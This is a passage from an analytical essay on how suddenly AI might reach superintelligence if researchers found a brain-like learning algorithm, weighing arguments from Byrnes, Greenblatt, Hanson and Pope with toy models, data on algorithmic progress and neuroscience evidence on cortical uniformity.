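Patel calculates that Llama 3 uses 35 million times as much memory per token of a prompt as its weights take up per token of training text. This ratio measures storage, not learning, so we can't infer from it how much such a method would gain.

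The measured examples give little reason to expect huge gains from reusing trained models' priors. Most of them recover abilities the old model already had, and the artificial priors bring small gains. Developers still need large numbers of expert examples to teach a pretrained model a new skill. The models may contain useful priors that current training methods can't use, or they may lack the right priors altogether, in which case a single insight into how to use them would produce no gain.

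A jump that depends on borrowed priors would favour the few companies with the strongest pretrained models. They could also adopt a new design cheaply if converting a model continues to need only a tiny fraction of the original training data. Byrnes, by contrast, expects even small groups to be able to train his kind of AGI from scratch.

Outsiders could use models whose weights are public, as Chen and colleagues did with Qwen3. They would have more trouble using a private model as a teacher. The method of Raje and colleagues needs the teacher's probabilities for every token, and a company can sell access to its model's answers without revealing these probabilities.

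## One decisive idea or many useful parts

How suddenly AI could match the brain's efficiency depends less on the brain's complexity than on how many parts AI still lacks and how much each would add. Neuroscientists distinguish more than 150 areas in the human brain, and *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* considers the possibility that the brain needs many distinct mechanisms, perhaps evolved under different pressures. But AI may already have counterparts for most of these mechanisms. If the brain had a thousand parts and AI lacked only one, finding it could cause a sudden jump in efficiency. Even a simple design could arrive gradually if researchers discovered it piece by piece and each piece helped.

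### Twenty parts and a millionfold gain

Suppose AI needs a million times more computation than it would with a complete brain-like algorithm. If the algorithm has twenty missing parts and researchers find one every six months, they will finish in ten years.

If researchers find two useful parts a year and each part doubles efficiency, efficiency improves fourfold every year. After ten years it has improved by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, without any single decisive breakthrough.

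Now suppose one part is worth a factor of 10,000 and the other nineteen contribute equally to the remaining factor of 100. Each of the nineteen then adds about 27 percent (1.274<sup>19</sup> ≈ 100). At the pace of these smaller parts, a 10,000-fold gain would take 19 years, but the large part produces it in six months.

Parts may also help only in combination. If they work in groups of five, efficiency rises 32-fold every two and a half years. If the algorithm needs all twenty, efficiency doesn't improve until researchers find the last one. The table shows the total efficiency gain since the start, assuming researchers find the large part fifteenth.

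| How the parts contribute | After 5 years | After 7 years | After 7.5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubles efficiency | 1,000 | 16,000 | 33,000 | 1 million |
| One is worth 10,000, the rest share 100 | 11 | 30 | 300,000 | 1 million |
| They work only in groups of five | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33,000 | 1 million |
| They work only all together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 million |

If the parts work only when all of them are in place, researchers might never finish, because they couldn't tell whether any one part was right until they had the rest. Neuroscientists can partly avoid this problem by comparing a proposed part with recordings of real neurons.

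In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt counts an advance as a huge jump if it is worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. A single part worth a 10,000-fold increase would qualify, but a group of parts worth a 32-fold increase would not. He puts the chance of such a jump at 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20 percent at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence.

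Greenblatt also estimates that, near the level of the best people, a tenfold increase in effective compute would raise an AI's ability by about 1.2 human standard deviations. A 10,000-fold increase would then raise it by 4.8 standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average person to the best in a million. AlphaZero gained more from extra computation, perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations among Go players for each factor of ten. The same gain in efficiency could therefore have a much larger effect with one algorithm than with another.

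### Making up for missing parts with computation

Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He challenges people to name one if they expect a slow takeoff.

Greenblatt thinks early versions of AGI might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and he expects the algorithmic work needed to remove that disadvantage to take a while.

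The model with twenty equal parts shows how this could happen. With ten parts missing, Byrnes's algorithm would need about 1,000 times its final 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4. A large company could therefore train AGI five years before anyone found the last part. A training run as large as the largest of 2026, extrapolated at 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, could make up for almost 18 missing parts.

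Even a part that cuts training compute by a factor of 10,000 might not be needed for the first AGI. With only that part missing, training would take 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which large companies could afford. Discovering the decisive idea later would suddenly make AGI cheap and widely available, but the richest developers would already have it.

This works only if extra computation can replace a missing part, and for some parts it may not. Byrnes thinks that anything that could keep brain-like AI from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from doing impressive work. If he is right, early versions would be failures that few people outside the field would notice, rather than expensive AGIs.

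### Whether evolution could have built an all-or-nothing brain

One of Byrnes's commenters argues that the way evolution works rules out such an algorithm. Evolution makes small changes to animals that already function and keeps the changes that help. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in about one step, which the commenter considers implausible.

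The commenter imagines about twenty innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Researchers who had found only some of them might be able to build an extremely expensive AGI, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. They would still have to find the rest to reach superintelligence.

This is a good argument against an algorithm that does nothing until every part is in place, and birds and octopuses support it, since simpler brains served them well. But it does not rule out a single part that gives a 10,000-fold improvement. The commenter concedes that the gains may be heavy-tailed, meaning that one innovation provides most of the total value even though each earlier one helped a little. Natural selection would keep a much larger improvement just as it would keep one of 27 percent. Evolution would probably have needed many small steps to build such a valuable part, but a researcher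 who understood it could take them all at once.

The sizes of past improvements in machine learning give some indication of how uneven future gains might be. However, Byrnes argues that LLMs' long series of improvements comes from their reliance on data and computation, and that brain-like AI would not share this reliance.

Another commenter replies that people may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder machines that worked. But someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Later parts rely on earlier ones, so a builder who starts with the later ones gets no benefit from them. Similarly, a part of the brain that helped an ancient fish may now be useless without others that evolved around it.

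Developers could avoid this problem by copying simpler brains first, or by using existing AI methods in place of the parts they don't yet understand. Byrnes thinks substitution would not help much, because researchers already know and use the other important components, including learning from errors in predicted reward. He thinks only the cortex is missing, so AI developers are already in the position of the engine builder who lacks one part.

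A commenter who has worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, disagrees about which piece is missing. They think the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, and that LLMs have no equivalent of the regions beneath it. If so, AGI would probably be an LLM with some additions. That sounds more gradual, but one addition could still improve the system far more than the others.

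The commenter who compares the brain to a steam engine also suggests that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. To get from rats to people, evolution had to supply a larger brain with more blood and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher could change one number and buy more chips. If so, progress might be gradual up to the level of a rat and very fast afterwards.

An advance made of many small parts could still arrive quickly. Byrnes expects that once people understand in outline how the brain works, they can quickly find the remaining tricks in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. If researchers found one of the twenty parts every week, the millionfold gain would take less than five months. Greenblatt thinks something like this is possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research. Most of the neuroscience papers describe what neurons do without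 explaining what that activity is for, so turning them into working algorithms could easily take years.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in 2008, before LLMs existed, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thinks a mind's power comes mostly from content, the large stock of knowledge and specialised methods it has accumulated. He expects progress to be spread out because many people would have to supply this content. Yudkowsky thinks architecture, the way a mind is organised, can matter far more.

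Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet the team never became extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thinks most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

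Hanson doesn't think progress is always spread out in this way. He lists conditions under which one competitor could get far ahead of the others, including "lumpy design", in which quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added that the gaps between competitors are larger when their designs differ more, and when a competitor can use its own output to improve itself. He thinks self-improvement and the advantages that build up from earlier successes explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson saw no reason why AIs would benefit more from such advantages than human teams with good tools.

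Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that people add to their existing abilities, but much weaker evidence about a better learning algorithm, because his team's tools improved while their brains stayed the same. A better learner could collect many of the small insights itself.

LLMs have partly confirmed both views. Their abilities depend on an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson would expect, but a short training program can absorb that content in months. So a mind that contains a great deal can be built quickly, at least when other minds have already written the content down.

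In *General Evolvable Brains*, Hanson suggests that general intelligence may depend less on any particular mental tool than on having an unusually large set of them, along with simple, general ways to search for useful combinations. With so many tools, the brain could do most tasks in many different ways, so adding or losing one would make little difference. This supports the view that progress will be gradual. But the search method is also a part, and it could be the decisive one. If LLMs already contain most of the tools, a much better way of combining them might cause the kind of jump that Hanson doubts.

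### Culture and the human jump

A modest change in the brain preceded an enormous increase in what humans could do, which seems to be a precedent for a sudden jump in AI. Pope, like Cannell, attributes this increase to culture, and he concludes that it is no precedent for AI.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* compares the speeds of learning and evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies. If human culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when people could pass on what they had learned.

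Pope sees no similar waste in AI development. Companies put most of their computation into a few large training runs and don't discard billions of small ones. He also points out that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each year's largest run uses four times as much computation as the previous year's, all the earlier ones together used only a third as much as the latest, so reusing all of that work would add little.

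His argument weakens one of Byrnes's premises. If human progress came mostly from culture, the fact that one brain design produced both stone tools and rockets is weaker evidence that the design is powerful. But his argument does not explain how a child learns from only 100 million words. Culture gives the child good teachers and well-chosen lessons, but LLMs also learn from what culture has produced, and they need far more of it. An algorithmic jump therefore remains possible even if human history contains no example of one.

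Culture also depends on brains that can learn from others, and a small improvement in that ability can have a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on 90 percent of what it knows. Total knowledge then levels off at 10 units. At 99 percent it levels off at 100 units, and at 100 percent it keeps growing indefinitely. So brains could have improved smoothly while their achievements jumped. The same could happen in AI if a modest new part removed a bottleneck for the rest of the system.

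LLMs' inability to retain what they learn from a prompt may be such a bottleneck. A method that let millions of copies keep and share what they learned would resemble the arrival of culture. Pope doubts that AI has an untapped gain of around a billionfold, and he is probably right that any gain would be smaller, because models start with most of recorded culture and developers can already train new models on transcripts of what earlier ones did. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems do AI research or deliberately gather new training data, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump.

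## How long it takes to turn an insight into a working system

If someone discovered the brain's learning algorithm, its effect on AI would still depend on how much work it took to make the algorithm useful.

### Byrnes's estimate

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time to get from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By contrast, he says, *AI 2027* projects that LLM developers will need millions of person-years for the same progress.

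He measures the time from the first impressive result that LLMs can't match, not from the insight. Before that result, which may take many years to reach, he expects the algorithm to be a minor specialty with a few enthusiasts. His view is therefore consistent with a long struggle to make the algorithm work at all, but not with a long period in which it is useful without being superhuman.

Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a simple core. He also compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which started from random play. Reaching the level of a skilled human was the hard part, and going far beyond it took little extra research. Developers of a brain-like system could similarly improve it by adding neurons, running it faster, making it more curious and letting copies share what they learn.

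Someone who expects a slow takeoff might reply that developers will use these advantages earlier, to make up for a poor algorithm. In response, Byrnes challenges them to name a bottleneck that would hold back a system already doing impressive things. If researchers did get stuck, he expects existing neuroscience papers to help them.

If each training run takes a couple of weeks, two years allows about 50 runs in sequence and many more in parallel. He even thinks a single run could go from unimpressive to superintelligent.

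The challenge to name a bottleneck is weaker than it looks, because engineers often learn what limits a system only by building it.

### An inefficient first version

Greenblatt suggests that efficiency may be the bottleneck, since he thinks early versions might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. He says it would take "a while" to remove this disadvantage, but doesn't estimate how many years.

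One commenter on the essay estimates that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly the computation of a human lifetime, costs $200,000. A run 1,000 times as large would cost $200 million, and few companies could afford many of those. Progress would be slow if researchers had to learn mainly from runs of that size.

Byrnes expects researchers to remove most of the inefficiency early, while the system still seems irrelevant. He argues that nobody would sit through a year-long training run if a few months of work could make it much faster. That is plausible for slow code, which shows up in any small test, but some flaws become visible only in large runs.

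### How long earlier ideas took

The table covers four earlier advances. It uses the date of the match for AlphaGo's first win and publication or announcement dates for everything else. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

| | Core idea | First striking result | Strong system | Time from idea to strong system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | June 2017: the Transformer design | February 2019: GPT-2 writes coherent paragraphs | March 2023: GPT-4 | Almost 6 years |
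| Diffusion models | March 2015: learning to reverse the addition of noise | June 2020: realistic faces | April 2022: DALL-E 2 | 7 years |
| AlphaGo line | December 2014: deep networks predict experts' Go moves | October 2015: AlphaGo beats a professional | October 2017: AlphaGo Zero | Almost 3 years |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | March 2022: training a model on its own successful reasoning | September 2024: OpenAI's o1 | December 2024: OpenAI's o3 | Almost 3 years |

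The starting dates are debatable. AlphaGo, for example, also relied on a search method from 2006, and a backgammon program had learned by playing against itself in the early 1990s. All four ideas in the table succeeded, and it leaves out any that researchers gave up on.

Byrnes's estimate of two years of clock time should be compared with the time from the first striking result to the strong system. That took three months for reasoning, about two years for diffusion models and the AlphaGo line, and four years for Transformers. His estimate falls within this range, although of these systems only AlphaGo Zero was far beyond human ability, and only at Go.

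The amount of labour varied more. Hundreds of people worked on GPT-4. The main papers on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero each have about 20 authors, which suggests roughly 40 person-years over the two years between the systems. That is not much more than Byrnes's upper limit. But Go is an unusually easy subject for research, because a computer can play millions of games under exact rules and every game has a winner. Researchers developing an AI to found companies would get much slower and less reliable feedback.

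Researchers had been working on the method behind reasoning models for years, but outsiders saw most of the improvement at once. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* describes FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best model had scored about 2 percent. A little over a month after the test appeared, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25 percent.

### AlphaGo Zero's climb through the human range

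Chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur level to beating the best players. AlphaGo Zero did it within a single training run, which Greenblatt uses to estimate how much computation that improvement takes. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, one version went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to slightly above the best. It gained 1.9 standard deviations of human ability while its total computation grew less than threefold, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

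He thinks this rate is somewhat misleading. Changes in the training settings can make improvement within a single run look too fast, and the larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. With his range of 2 to 4 standard deviations, going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to one far better than any human (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

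At the 1.2 standard deviations he expects for AI in general, the same climb would take about 40,000 times as much computation. If compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms did not improve, reaching that amount would take about seven and a half years. Better algorithms or a large cluster that was already available would shorten that time.

AlphaGo Zero's 25 hours support Byrnes's view that a finished algorithm can pass through the human range quickly. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly researchers can finish an algorithm, because DeepMind had already spent years on AlphaGo Zero's predecessors.

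### Where language models' gains came from

Researchers have studied the refinement of language models in more detail. One well-known estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Their method had three steps:

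1. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.
2. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how the difference in efficiency changed with the amount of computation.
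3. They extended these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and added estimates for some changes they had not tested.

The last step gave these results. The shares are on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
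| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most additional computation to make models larger. DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers corrected this in 2022, when they found that training data should grow as fast as model size.

The two largest gains are both scale-dependent, meaning they grow with the amount of computation. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolation, the gain was about 77-fold for a typical large training run in 2017 and 352-fold by 2023. Developers who switched once therefore benefited more as they bought more chips. Measured against an LSTM, their algorithms seemed to improve every year, even when nobody had invented anything new.

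This makes the history of LLMs look more like the result of one decisive idea than of many useful parts. But even the Transformer falls short of the 400-fold gain that Greenblatt counts as a huge jump. Its 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth in training compute. That figure also overstates the jump at the time, because Gundlach and colleagues used as their baseline a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, not the best alternative in 2017.

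The exact figures are uncertain. An article in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two designs. However, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total even if the difference between the designs grows 25 percent faster or slower with computation than the team measured.

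### Whether refinements have a long tail

Byrnes uses these results in his February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He describes an old disagreement between two schools. One holds that researchers quickly come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a long tail of refinements that take thousands of person-years to discover and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. A new kind of AI would mature slowly if the second school were right.

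He sides with the first. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small program by Karpathy that trains a language model for $73. The model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

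| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code that makes better use of the chips | 2.5 |

These factors are guesses, chosen to see whether his account could fit the total. Better data could plausibly be the largest. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from pages that people had linked to on Reddit, whereas nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational pages.

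Epoch's article gives a much higher rate of progress. Its best guess is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about a million.

The author doubts that a stream of new algorithms produced that factor, because the two models' designs are too similar. If one had, that would be strong evidence for a long tail. Better data and scale-dependent improvements seem more likely sources, although the author isn't sure they account for all of it.

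The evidence therefore favours Byrnes on the core algorithm, but there does seem to be a long tail of work on data and engineering. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data and have to keep rewriting code for new chips and larger clusters. If brain-like AI depended less on data, as Byrnes argues, much of this work would disappear, but developers would still have to build or choose the environments in which it learned.

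Byrnes's own figures also allow for an inefficient first version. He thinks better use of the hardware could make a hastily written program 20 times as efficient. With another tenfold improvement from the learning algorithm, the first version would need 200 times as much computation as a mature one. That is fairly close to Greenblatt's 1,000, and LLM researchers took about eight years to find the tenfold improvement. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to improve sooner because its training runs would be small enough to repeat often.

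LLMs are also only one case, and progress on their algorithms may be slow either because researchers are close to the limit of what this kind of system can do or because they are bad at finding the remaining improvements. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

### Why small experiments can miss a large improvement

Scale-dependent improvements are hard to discover on small hardware because much of their advantage appears only at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM as about 6-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 28-fold at 10<sup>17</sup>. A sixfold gain is easy to notice, but if an algorithm is only 20 percent more efficient in a small test, careful tuning of the old method may bring just as much. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even do worse than the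 alternatives in small experiments and better in large ones.

According to Forethought, Chinchilla scaling gives almost no advantage at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but a gain of about tenfold or more in the largest runs. Byrnes thinks it took until 2022 to discover partly because researchers had to compare many very large models to see it. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may also help more at larger scales. Forethought cites two studies in which their gain grew with computation and was larger than the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

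Forethought also quotes an estimate, apparently from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, that algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If every run had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the estimated gain would have been only 155-fold, mostly from the Transformer.

This counts against the idea that a small group will find the core of intelligence with a few chips, but how strongly depends on how much computation AGI needs. At the commenter's price, Byrnes's 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would cost about $13,000, so a university group could test its algorithm at full scale many times. At Cannell's estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one full test would cost between $700,000 and $67 million. In that case, a small group might abandon a good algorithm because the algorithm did nothing special in the tests the group could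 afford.

Scale dependence could also make a late discovery more valuable. Forethought points out that an algorithm worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if someone found it years later, when training runs were much larger. Its value would also be easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have been far better than an LSTM. So scale dependence makes a small group less likely to make the discovery, but a large company could still cause a jump if researchers had overlooked the idea for long enough.

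### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It counted a jump as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly qualified, or about one for every thousand years of trend. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked especially at trends where they suspected a jump.

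At this rate, a given trend would have about a 2.5 percent chance of a large jump within 25 years, the upper end of Byrnes's forecast. But the threshold for a large jump doesn't suit AI well. If computation grew fourfold every year, it would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>60</sup> in a century, and a far smaller jump could change the world. The historical rate is a good reason to expect large jumps to be rare, but it isn't enough to put a precise probability on a jump in AI.

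Byrnes mentions nuclear chain reactions as a possible precedent for his forecast. Nuclear weapons were suddenly thousands of times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight. But the first test came six and a half years after the discovery of fission in 1938, and the American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

High-temperature superconductors are a better precedent for a breakthrough by a small group with a simple idea. Two researchers at an IBM laboratory found the first of these ceramics in 1986, and within about a year other groups had raised the record temperature for superconductivity far above its earlier level. Turning the brittle materials into practical cables and magnets still took decades. A learning algorithm could spread faster because it is easy to copy, but a record laboratory result would still need more work to become a finished system.

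### Whether AI agents shorten the work

AI agents now do part of the work of turning an idea into a finished system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they help its researchers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

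The agents' success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' abilities may not have improved as much as the figures suggest.

Coming up with research ideas is a harder test for AI agents than doing routine tasks. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But the researchers also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In 2025 Byrnes expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools, like Google or a programming library. That comparison is now hard to defend, but he also said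 his forecast would change little if LLMs discovered the new algorithm.

The best evidence on overall speed comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

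Doubling the speed of research would not necessarily halve the time a new algorithm takes to mature. If the work would take five years, half of it spent waiting for large training runs and new data centres, agents that doubled the speed of the other half would reduce the total to three years and nine months. Agents can write code and run many small experiments, but improvements that depend on scale would still require large experiments.

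Faster research also makes a jump of a given size less of a discontinuity. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress is tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, effective compute grows 40-fold a year. A 400-fold jump then equals about 1.6 years of progress. If AI agents doubled the pace of software progress to 100-fold a year, the same jump would equal only one year. A brain-like algorithm might then reach superintelligence sooner than Byrnes expects but be less of a departure from the trend.

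## Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

An observation helps distinguish the compact-algorithm account from the costly-prior account only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Most evidence so far is about equally likely under both, and the most decisive tests need a learner that nobody has built.

### How far one observation should move an opinion

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change:

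new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the compact-algorithm account is right ÷ chance if the costly-prior account is right)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely. Suppose also that since 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the yearly chance of finding the brain's learning algorithm has been 2.5 percent on the compact-algorithm account and 0.5 percent on the costly-prior account. The chance of not finding it in 14 years is then 0.975<sup>14</sup>, or 70 percent, on the first account and 0.995<sup>14</sup>, or 93 percent, on the second. Because nobody has found it, the odds in favor of the compact-algorithm account fall from 1 to about 0.75, and its probability falls from 50 percent to 43 percent.

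The probability moves so little because the example assumes, as Byrnes does, that a short algorithm would be hard to find. In *Foom & Doom 1* he mentions that people were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. Someone who thought the algorithm was easy to find, with a 15 percent chance of discovery each year, would have put the chance of finding it by now at 90 percent, so their probability would fall much further, from 50 to 10 percent.

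Past failure may also be a poor guide to the next few years, because AI systems now do some of the searching. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, further proofs have come "fast and furious" since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

A small group might demonstrate an efficient learner that picks up many unrelated skills from scratch. Suppose the chance of this within ten years is 30 percent on the compact-algorithm account and 1 percent on the other. Such a demonstration would raise the probability of the compact-algorithm account from 43 to 96 percent, while ten years without one would lower it only to 35 percent.

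### How uniform the cortex is

Byrnes believes the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated throughout. The classic evidence comes from *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, in which Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) counted the neurons in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex. They found about 110 per strip in nearly every area they examined in mice, rats, cats, monkeys and people. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many.

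Later work found more variety. In *Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates*, Collins, Airey and colleagues (2010) reported clear differences in density between areas, especially in macaques and baboons. Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, used gene activity to sort almost 24,000 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex into 133 types. The two areas shared nearly all their inhibitory neuron types, but most excitatory types occurred in only one area.

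These differences could be adjustments to a common design, like different settings of one program, or they could be some of the priors that evolution had to find. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring how much worse an area would learn with another area's settings, which can't be done by counting cells.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

In *Experimentally induced visual projections into auditory thalamus and cortex*, Sur, Garraghty and Roe (1988) came closer to testing this by giving one brain area another area's input. They used newborn ferrets, whose brains are so immature that fibres from the eyes can still grow to new places. They destroyed the fibres' usual targets and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the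 auditory cortex.

The auditory cortex then developed much as visual cortex does. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found neurons there that responded to lines at particular angles, about as selectively as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neurons that responded to similar angles lay close together, but their overall map was less orderly than in normal visual cortex. The longer connections within the area were partway between the normal auditory and visual patterns.

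Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether ferrets could see with this cortex by rewiring only one side of each animal's brain. They taught the ferrets to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights that reached the normal side. When a light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. They could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

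If the cortex runs one general algorithm, auditory cortex rewired to receive visual input should process it nearly as well as visual cortex does. If the cortex depends on priors built separately into each area, rewired auditory cortex should be bad at vision. The ferret results are closer to the first prediction, but the animals' blurred vision and untidy visual map suggest that some local specialisation remains.

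Studies of people provide similar evidence. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, by Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), reports that the visual areas of people born blind respond to the meaning and structure of sentences. But Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that in such cases, an area that seems to take on a new function is mostly using abilities it already had in a weaker form. If they are right, these cases are weaker evidence that any piece of cortex can learn anything.

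The ferret results are fairly likely on both accounts, because evolution could have needed an enormous search to design one unit before copying it 100 million times, and important priors could also lie outside the cortex. If the results had a 90 percent chance of occurring on the compact-algorithm account and a 50 percent chance on the costly-prior account, they would raise the probability of the compact-algorithm account from 43 percent to 58 percent.

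### Newborn chicks and networks with the same view

Most comparisons between animals and machines are hard to interpret because the animals have had different experiences from the machines. Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University avoid this problem by controlling everything a newborn chick sees. Chicks can walk and look for themselves as soon as they hatch.

In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object recognition*, Wood (2013) describes the basic method:

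1. Chicks hatch in darkness and move to a chamber that contains no real objects, with a screen on each of two opposite walls.
2. For the first week they see a single virtual object, which turns back and forth through only 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, so they learn to stay near it.
3. In the second week, one screen shows this object from a new angle and the other shows an unfamiliar object. A camera records which one the chick stays near.

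The chicks recognised their object from new angles, although they had seen no other object while learning. This kind of recognition therefore needs very little variety in experience.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) then gave machines the same experience in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what an agent moving around in it would see. They trained Transformers on these images from random starting weights, with no labels. Each network learned to form similar representations of images that came close together in time. The networks solved the same recognition task as the chicks.

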